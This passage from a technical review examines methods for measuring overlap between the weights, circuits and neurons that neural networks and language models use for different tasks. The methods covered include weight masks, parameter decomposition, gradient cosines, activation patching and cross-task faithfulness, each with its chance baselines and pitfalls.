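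If the masks differ in size, the IoMin expected by chance is the fraction of the network's weights that the larger mask keeps. In the example with 100 and 40 weights, that is 0.1 for a network of 1,000 weights but 0.91 for a network of 110. An IoMin of 1 is therefore far above chance in the first network but only slightly above it in the second.

These formulas assume that masks are equally dense in every layer. Suppose that a network has two layers of equal size, and that both masks keep 90% of the weights in the first and 10% in the second. Each mask keeps half of the weights overall, so the formulas give a chance IoU of 0.33. But masks drawn at random within each layer have 41% of all weights in common and 59% in at least one, so their IoU is 0.69. A fair baseline therefore requires shuffling each mask within layers.

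### Addition and multiplication

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two more inputs indicated which operation to perform. One network was feedforward, with five layers of 2,000 units, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

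| Weights kept | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Inverse of addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Inverse of multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows are weaker evidence of clean separation than they appear. On addition examples, the input for "multiply" is always zero, so the weights leading from it have no effect and the penalty removes them. Even a network that used all its other weights for both operations could then fail at multiplication, only because it no longer received the instruction. With the addition mask, the feedforward network did add when instructed to multiply.

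The inverse masks, which remove the weights one operation uses, are more informative. The feedforward network still multiplied correctly 69% of the time without addition's weights, but it added correctly only 20% of the time without multiplication's. Much of addition evidently depends on weights that multiplication also uses. The LSTM could do almost nothing with either inverse mask, so its two operations share essential weights.

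The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between. The IoU was low partly because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the IoU could not have exceeded 1/3.8 = 0.26.

### One adder or two?

Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties of a modular network. Specialisation means that different functions use different weights, and reuse means that the same function uses the same weights wherever the network performs it. They used the test with addition and multiplication to examine specialisation, and concluded that networks have some tendency towards it.

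To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. A single adder in the middle layers would be enough for both. The feedforward network received the two pairs in separate passes so that it could use the same adder without interference.

The networks learned two adders instead. When the researchers removed the weights in the mask for a + b, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but stayed at 94% on the other. The LSTM's accuracy was 2% and 100%. Some of this difference was inevitable because the sums have separate input and output weights, so the researchers repeated the test, removing only weights in the middle layers. Accuracy was then 16% and 97% for the LSTM, and 7% and 62% for the feedforward network, whose adders were less independent.

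They also checked that the method could detect reuse. After training a feedforward network, they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which forced both sums through the same middle layers. The masks for those layers then matched almost perfectly.

Together, the two experiments suggest that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Addition and multiplication had the same inputs and outputs and overlapped most there, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs overlapped little. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, the network has to bring c and d into the form in which the adder receives a and b, using ordinary weights that must also transform the data.

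Reuse was also rare when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. As long as the network had spare capacity, each task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones, even though a new first layer could have undone each scrambling and left the later layers unchanged.

Specialisation appeared even in image classifiers, which researchers usually expect to rely on shared features. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of ten classes and left the output layer intact. Performance on the omitted class fell by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a network of 110 layers. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

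### Repeated searches can find different masks

A mask identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a task, but other sets may be sufficient too. In the double-addition experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed only the middle-layer weights in the mask for a + b and left the input and output layers whole. The network still got about 90% of both sums right, because it had spare paths through the middle layers that the mask didn't include.

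Training the mask twice for the same task gives a measure of this uncertainty. Csordás and colleagues did so for 100 pairs of image classes and found an average IoU of 0.93. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, report much less stable masks. They trained three masks for one function in the same image network, with the same settings, and the masks kept 225,866, 685,279 and 219,003 weights. The IoU of the last two can't be higher than 219,003/685,279 = 0.32. An IoU of 0.3 between two different functions would therefore suggest a real difference in the first study, but could come from retraining alone in the second.

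The uncertainty extends beyond weight masks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits in one small network could reproduce its behaviour with zero error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, an effect it calls "phantom specialization". Two tasks can therefore appear to use different parts of a network because the search happened to pick different copies of the same mechanism.

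As one remedy, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) adds a penalty unless the rest of the network, selected by the inverse mask, makes nearly random predictions. This pushes the mask to include at least one weight from every spare path. But removing one essential weight is enough to disable a path, so the mask may still leave out most of the path.

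*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) builds a mask without training it, by setting each of a network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and selecting those with the largest effects. This makes the result repeatable, but two weights that can replace each other may both look unnecessary.

### Pruning can create a function

In the three-feature layer, A = x1 + x2. If we cut the weight that brings x2 to A's head, the head outputs x1. A mask trained to produce x1 would therefore succeed, although neither output was x1 before pruning. A successful mask can be evidence of a function that the search created by pruning rather than one the network already computed.

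Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, where the other three followed a rule with two parts, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. For each part, they trained a mask to pick out the weights responsible, then removed those weights from the network. In most of the networks, removing the weights for "inside" reduced performance more on examples that depended on that part than on examples that depended on contact. A small language model trained on rules of grammatical agreement gave similar results.

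In a control that repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, the masks could still isolate one part of a rule and exclude the other, even though these networks had learned nothing. But removing the weights that a mask selected no longer had the expected effect. The image networks fell to chance on everything, and the language model often kept the function that the mask was supposed to contain and lost the other one. Most of the results for trained networks differed significantly from these controls, but three sets did not. A mask alone is therefore weak evidence, and the ablation and the random-network control are both necessary.

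Two further results suggest that masks on trained networks often find real mechanisms. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Csordás and colleagues applied masks to only the early or only the late layers, and in nearly all cases the masked half still worked with the unmasked half. If pruning had created a new procedure, the halves would probably have been incompatible.

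The same question arises in large models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found masks that make language models of over a billion weights predict the next word from the current word alone, using only about 10 million weights. The full models use much more context, so finding such a mask doesn't show that the full model makes this prediction as a step. The method of removal can also matter, and weight masks remove weights only by setting them to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

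### How much pruning changes the score

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) trained masks on two networks that estimate the value of each action. In the first, the four tasks were to collect objects of different colours in a simple grid world. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to find different species. All tasks shared 96.84% of the weights that at least one task used in the first network, and 98.23% in the second.

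The masks removed only about 13% and 33% of the weights, so chance overlap would also be high. If four masks each kept a random 87% of the weights, all four would share about 58% of the weights that at least one kept. The observed figure is well above this, but Liu and colleagues found that some units contributed very little to any task, which may explain the difference. If every mask removed those units' weights and kept everything else, the masks would match perfectly, whether or not the tasks needed the remaining weights.

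Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty would have removed unnecessary weights, but whether it did depends on its strength. Raising the penalty until performance starts to fall would show how much of the overlap is essential. The second network had also learned a mediocre strategy that worked about equally well on every task, so it may hardly have distinguished the tasks.

Over 80% of the few task-specific weights in both networks came from the inputs that indicate the task. As in the arithmetic experiment, such an input is zero during every other task, so the masks for those tasks can drop its weights without changing the output.

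Csordás and colleagues found that outputs share more weights in networks too small to learn their tasks well, and that the percentage shared still changed with size among networks large enough for the task. Comparing IoU across networks is therefore risky unless their size and performance are similar.

### Dividing weights into components

Masks treat each weight as a separate part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that reading individual parameters assumes that the network's mechanisms line up with them. This can fail in a matrix of only four weights:

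[2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1].

Semicolons separate the rows. Suppose task A's inputs always have the form (t, t) and task B's always have the form (t, −t). Each task needs both non-zero weights on the left, so their masks have an IoU of 1. But the second matrix on the right maps every input from A to zero, and the first maps every input from B to zero. A therefore needs only the first component and B only the second, so the IoU of the components is 0.

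Parameter decomposition searches for components like these. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made an earlier version of the method require less computation and depend less on its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version to a small language model. This version writes each weight matrix as a sum of components, each the product of one column and one row. A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each position in a text. The training objective is to make as few components necessary as possible, while keeping the output the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed.

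Parameter decomposition's requirement about combinations is stricter than a mask's. Suppose two weights add 5 and −5 to output A, and output B needs only the first. A mask for A can drop both because they cancel, so it has no overlap with B's mask. But removing B's weight shifts A by 5. Parameter decomposition counts both weights as necessary for A, so it detects this dependence. Applying the inverse of B's mask would also reveal it.

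The model had 67 million weights in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at any one position. Two random sets of 205 from those 10,000 would share only about four components, so even a modest overlap between two tasks would stand out, unless it consisted of components that nearly every text needs.

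The decomposition is still approximate. With only the necessary components, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary components. The divergence from the original output, which is 0 for identical outputs, was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search may not be desirable, but divergence this large shows that some components the method labels unnecessary matter in combination.

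### Gradient conflict

Another measure of sharing comes from training. The gradient g_A lists how quickly the error on task A would rise if each shared weight increased, and g_B does the same for task B. Their cosine is

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

A negative cosine means that the tasks conflict. *Recon* (2023) explains that taking a small step of size η to reduce A's error changes B's error by about −η g_A·g_B, so B's error increases when the product is negative. With g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.32, and a step of 0.01 lowers A's error by about 0.05 and raises B's by about 0.01.

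*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) also calculates a conflict rate, the proportion of recorded training steps with a negative cosine. Two unrelated directions have a negative cosine half of the time, so this rate should be compared with 50%. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a negative cosine between writing reports and meeting clinical constraints in 53.8% of cases and concludes that the two are in intrinsic conflict, although that figure is only slightly above 50%.

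The choice of examples can distort the cosine too. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) interprets positive values as evidence of shared mechanisms, but only if both gradients come from the same inputs. In a dataset where every molecule had labels for every task, gradient similarity closely tracked an independent measure of how the tasks were related (r = 0.94). The agreement weakened as the researchers reduced the overlap between the tasks' sets of molecules.

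Even with identical inputs, the cosine describes the next training step, not the computation the network has learned. Suppose both outputs equal wx, and their errors are (w − 1)²/2 and (w − 3)²/2. At w = 0, the gradients are −1 and −3, so the cosine is 1. At w = 2, the gradients are 1 and −1, so the cosine is −1, although both outputs still depend on w in the same way.

At w = 2 the sum of the errors is also at its minimum. At any minimum of the sum, the two gradients on the shared weights add up to zero, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite, regardless of how much structure the outputs share. A task that the network already performs perfectly has a gradient of zero even on weights that the task depends on.

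The cosine also does not reliably predict how well joint training will work. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients in each pass through the training data and found that conflict did not correlate well with the networks' performance.

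## Overlap between circuits in language models

Researchers can also compute gradients with respect to activations instead of weights, which helps identify the parts of a trained model that produce its answer to a prompt. They use these gradients to find circuits in language models, then compare the circuits for two tasks much as they compare weight masks.

Each layer of a transformer language model has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that processes each position in the text separately. Each head and MLP reads a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because any component can affect any later one, we can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and their possible effects as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph.

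### From paired prompts to a circuit

The search starts with two prompts that need different answers but are otherwise as similar as possible. After the clean prompt "Ann and Tom went home. Tom gave a ring to", the model should write "Ann". In the corrupted prompt, Ann gives the ring, so the right answer is "Tom". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case.

Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. The usual measure of the effect is the change in m, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If m falls, the answer depends on information in that component. Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts can't change m, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the circuit covers. In this example, the method doesn't detect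 any component that responds only to the sentence's template.

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If component c has activation a_c, its score is

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂m/∂a_c,

where x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt, and the gradient ∂m/∂a_c comes from the clean run.

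This estimate can miss an important component if its gradient is zero. Suppose m = min(a, 1), and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the score is also 0. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points, at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

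The combined method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) describe a version that scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the average gradient at the receiving component. They keep the highest-scoring 2.5% or 5% of edges, or the smallest set that preserves 85% of the behaviour. Repeating the procedure for another task gives a second set, and the Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two.

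### Running a task on another task's circuit

The Jaccard index weights every component equally. Suppose the correct circuit is a chain of ten components, each of which depends on the one before it. A circuit with nine of them and one wrong component has a Jaccard index of 9/11 ≈ 0.82 with the correct circuit but may be useless for the task.

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the circuit for task B can support task A. The researcher runs the model on A's clean prompt and replaces everything outside B's circuit with activations from A's corrupted prompt. Only the list of parts comes from B. If m(A←B) is the resulting logit difference, the faithfulness is

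F(A,B) = [m(A←B) − m(x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)],

averaged over A's prompts. If m is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 with only B's circuit intact, the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Scores can be negative or exceed 1, and they become unstable if the clean and corrupted prompts give nearly the same m.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied this test to addition and to a task that requires recalling which object is in which box. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, neither circuit could perform the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

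A single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the separate circuits had scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. Of the single circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither. High faithfulness on a set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the model handles them all with one mechanism. The two separate circuits shared many edges even though neither supported the other task.

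### Early evidence of reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. One task was indirect object identification. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a red cup, a blue key and a black pen, and asks for the colour of one of them.

They patched attention heads and worked backwards from the output. In the name task, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. "Inhibition" heads use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from Tom, and "mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. In the colour task, largely the same heads detect the repeated object and copy a colour. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads and direct attention towards the right answer instead of away from a wrong one.

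The two circuits shared 25 heads. Another four were only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the Jaccard index was 25/32 = 0.78. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues note that a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with that model's name circuit.

The researchers' best evidence comes from trying to improve the model's accuracy on the colour task, which was only 49.6%. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers made these heads, and another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This rise is weak evidence by itself because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make the change. But changing the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less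 to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This suggests that the two groups of heads interact in the same way for names and colours.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied operations that edit strings of symbols. They found that circuits for similar operations overlap and can combine to represent more complex operations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that such studies don't establish whether the shared parts implement an algorithm for those tasks or are necessary for every task.

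### Six tasks in five models

To distinguish these possibilities, Li and Subramani compared six tasks with little obvious connection: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, one easy and one hard. The five models had 2.6 to 4 billion weights. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradient with modified rules, for example by treating attention weights as constants.

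For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They measured reuse within a task as the fraction of a prompt's selected components that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over the task's prompts.

They then set all the activations in a circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Let D(A,B) be the drop in accuracy on task A when they ablate B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is

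D(A,A) − the average of D(A,B) over the other five tasks.

A gap near zero means removing another task's circuit harms performance on task A about as much as removing A's own circuit does. The study also repeated the procedure with individual neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
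| Extra damage compared with removing random parts (share of original accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, activations set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, activations set to their average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but the resulting circuits are hardly specific to their tasks. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

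The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task averaged only 0.23. If one study's grammar circuit is compared with another's arithmetic circuit, the tasks could therefore look separate only because the studies used different methods.

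### Why whole components overlap

MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and MLP blocks make up nearly all of the roughly 24 components in a circuit found by EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26 ≈ 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The measured indices in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

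The ablations have a similar problem. Removing 24 of 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin the model for any task, so the specificity gap would be near zero even if the tasks used these blocks very differently. A random control also can't match the circuit's composition, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit.

Llama 3.2 3B is a better test because a typical circuit contains about 40 of its 672 attention heads and 20 of its 28 MLP blocks. Two random circuits with the same numbers of heads and blocks would have a Jaccard index of about 0.16. The average sizes that Li and Subramani report for this model imply an index of about 0.3 to 0.4, so circuits for different tasks overlap about twice as much as expected by chance.

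All six EAP-IG circuits in this model shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The circuits with the fewest MLP blocks had about 16, so 14 was close to the maximum possible overlap. If each circuit's MLP blocks had been chosen at random, all six would have shared only about three. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks perform general operations such as retrieving stored knowledge, but they didn't test what the blocks do.

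One of the three heads, in layer 4, directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little. Another, in layer 15, directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in addition problems and the names in the name task. The third, in layer 9, attends strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The heads in layers 9 and 15 could be general-purpose heads that retrieve whatever information is relevant to the current task.

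Li and Subramani also ablated smaller sets of components. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, using a stricter definition of a circuit that required each component to appear for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, removing the components found only in one task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

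For addition, however, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on that task but only 25% on the others. The test can therefore detect task-specific components when they exist. The smaller ablations also make it less likely that the low specificity elsewhere came only from ruining the whole model.

### Neurons and sparse features

Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, whose circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Removing a task's own neurons usually did much more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit, so most of a prompt's neurons recurred in fewer than half of the prompts.

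This comparison changes the size of the parts and also leaves out attention heads. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification had no effect on the task, which would be expected if attention heads do most of the computation, as the circuit in GPT-2 suggests. The circuits also differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit contained about 6,900 neurons for the colour questions and only about 170 for the hard science questions, so part of the specificity gap for the colour questions may reflect the number of neurons removed. Size can't be the main explanation overall, because removing random sets of the same size did much less damage.

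The corrupted prompts also affect what these circuits contain. For the science questions, Li and Subramani changed the order of the options so that the right answer moved, for example, from B to D. The resulting circuits may have more to do with finding the right letter than with science. Under RelP, the component circuits for the colour questions overlapped with those for the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86, which is consistent with a shared mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions.

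Circuits can also be built from features instead of neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate a layer's activations by adding up a few directions, or features, from a large collection. Li and Subramani used such features in Gemma 2 2B. Relative to the model's original accuracy, the average specificity gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for whole components. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Average reuse within a task was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the increase came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

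The name task shows why the recurring features may not describe the computation. Removing the 256 features in its circuit left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

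### How much overlap to expect within one task

An overlap of 0.56 between two tasks is easier to interpret if we know how much versions of the same task overlap. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, for 136 pairs across three models.

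Each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit in only 43 pairs. This was true in only one direction in 86 pairs, and in neither direction in seven. In some of the asymmetric pairs, one circuit may contain the other, which would make intersection over minimum more informative than the Jaccard index.

| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
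|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| One circuit transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

On the box task, in a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the circuits for questions about neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but the circuits for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that position and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

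Circuits for variants of a single task may overlap no more than circuits for the unrelated tasks that Li and Subramani compared. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Rai and colleagues counted the top 5% of edges and Li and Subramani counted components. A researcher therefore needs a baseline from the same method and model, such as the overlap between circuits for two versions of one task. In these results, the Jaccard index also barely distinguishes circuits that transfer both ways from circuits that transfer only one way.

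Another useful baseline is the overlap between two prompts that present the same task in different ways. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as a request for the capital of Japan, with lists of examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words from the model's vocabulary, describes the task. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were common to both kinds of prompt. If 73% of each set of heads was also in the other, the Jaccard index would be 0.73/1.27 = 0.57.

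They also tested whether the heads do the same thing in both cases. They averaged the heads' activations over one kind of prompt and inserted the averages into a prompt that gave only the country. Activations from instructions and from examples increased accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not. The currency control is important because related tasks use some of the same heads. Matching effects are better evidence of a common task representation than the 73% overlap alone.

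### The same head in a different role

Two tasks can also use the same head for different information. Yang, Li and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of a Llama model whose output corresponds to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A Jaccard index counts this head as common to both tasks, even though its output represents different information in each.

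*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) examined such changes in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt stated which connections existed between three points, A, B and C. Only the instruction changed. One version asked whether there was a path from A through B to C, and another asked whether A was connected directly to C.

They selected three attention heads at increasing depths and measured how strongly each one influenced later parts of the model. To do this, they shifted a head's output up and down by δ = 2 standard deviations along a direction that distinguishes the two instructions. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the resulting activations at a later component, the influence is

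(z⁺ − z⁻) / 2δ.

In the smallest model, the first head's influence on the third head was 0.0107 under the path instruction and 0.0238 under the direct-connection instruction. The first head's influence on the second changed from −0.0145 to 0.0010. An edge between two heads can therefore be in both tasks' circuits but differ in strength or sign.

In two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also changed the task without changing the written prompt. The prompt asked about the first listed fact, and the researchers edited an early layer by adding a vector that represented the difference between asking about the second fact and asking about the first. They also made the reverse edit. Counting edits in both directions, the models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits changed no answers. In Gemma, the second fact's share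 of one head's total response to the three facts rose by 79 percentage points, and its share of a later head's response rose by 97 points.

Whether the heads' role changed depends on how we describe it. We could say a head represents the first fact in one task and the second fact in the other. We could also say it does the same job in both, passing on whichever fact the instruction selects, like the unit that passed on p under one instruction and q under another. Under either description, the two tasks use the same head with different intermediate values.

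The measured change in the heads' influence is less uniform than the change in what they respond to. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response from an earlier head's, using a linear map fitted either to the current task or to the average of the two tasks. The map for the current task reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Restoring a single head to its original output reversed at most about 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer, so although the heads illustrate how roles can change, none of them controls the switch between tasks.

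### A shared algorithm or general infrastructure

High overlap between two circuits could mean that the tasks use the same algorithm, or that both use components the model needs for almost any text. The evidence favours the second explanation when the overlap is measured in whole MLP blocks. Circuits for unrelated tasks contain the same blocks, removing the blocks in one task's circuit also disables the other tasks, and the overlap mostly disappears when circuits are compared neuron by neuron. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can need the same block but use different parts of it.

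The evidence from Merullo and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection, because they counted only attention heads and their intervention changed later heads as the proposed algorithm predicts. Kisako and colleagues compared edges and found largely separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic, so unrelated tasks don't overlap heavily under every method.

Comparison with an unrelated task would make many claims of a shared algorithm easier to assess. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic written as symbols, computer code and word problems. The three-way overlap is highest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and falls as the sets grow. The paper argues that a large pool of generic neurons would instead make the overlap rise steadily with set size. But a small group of neurons that are important for every task would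 also produce an early peak. Checking whether the same neurons rank highly in a task without arithmetic would show whether they are specific to arithmetic.

The tasks should also have different kinds of answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse of attention heads between a symbolic task and one in ordinary language, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. As the paper acknowledges, this design can't show whether the tasks share a way of combining evidence or only a way of producing the answer.

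The distinction between algorithm and infrastructure isn't always sharp. Finding the relevant word in a prompt and copying it is a simple algorithm, but many tasks need it. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing general operations like this may help models handle new tasks. If so, the shared components deserve study in their own right.

Overlap can also predict performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares how 13 models handle sums written in digits and the same sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words. The top 1% of units for digits had an average Jaccard index of 0.145 with those for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Chance would give about 0.005. Median accuracy fell in the same order, from 87.4% for digits to 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. Models whose English circuit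 overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian (0.47).

If the overlap consisted only of components that every prompt needs, there would be no obvious reason for it to track accuracy. But it is unclear which causes the other. A model may succeed in English because it can reuse its method for digits, or the overlap may be low in Italian because a model that gets nearly every sum wrong has no working Italian circuit to find. A researcher could test for reuse directly by taking problems that a model solves in both formats, copying an intermediate result from a problem written in digits into a different problem written in words, and checking whether the answer changes by the predicted amount.

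## Whether language and reasoning use separate neurons

Overlaps between tasks are easier to interpret when a theory predicts which of them should be high, and neuroscience offers such a theory. Brain scans suggest that people use one network of regions for language and another for formal reasoning, such as mathematics, logic and computer code. A third network handles social reasoning (about other people's beliefs and feelings), and a fourth handles physical reasoning (about how objects behave). As similar evidence, Kisako and colleagues cite patients with brain damage who had severe trouble with grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested operations.

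*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) applies the division between language and thought in the human brain to language models. It uses "formal linguistic competence" for abilities, such as grammar, that depend on the language network in people. "Functional" competence covers what people do with language, including reasoning and recalling facts. The division is controversial even for brains. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some critics object to its heavy reliance on brain scans, while others reject the distinction itself.

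If training gives language models similar divisions, two tasks should share many neurons when they come from the same domain and few when they come from different domains. Low overlap between domains would not be enough to show such a division, because tasks within a domain might share just as few neurons.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Their tasks consist of minimal pairs, prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, one task is to identify how Ali feels, given that Ali just won a competition. Changing "won" to "lost" changes the correct answer from joyful to sad.

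They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron on each pair, then summed the scores over all pairs in a task. They counted the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, as the task's neurons. They compared different tasks' sets of neurons using the Jaccard index.

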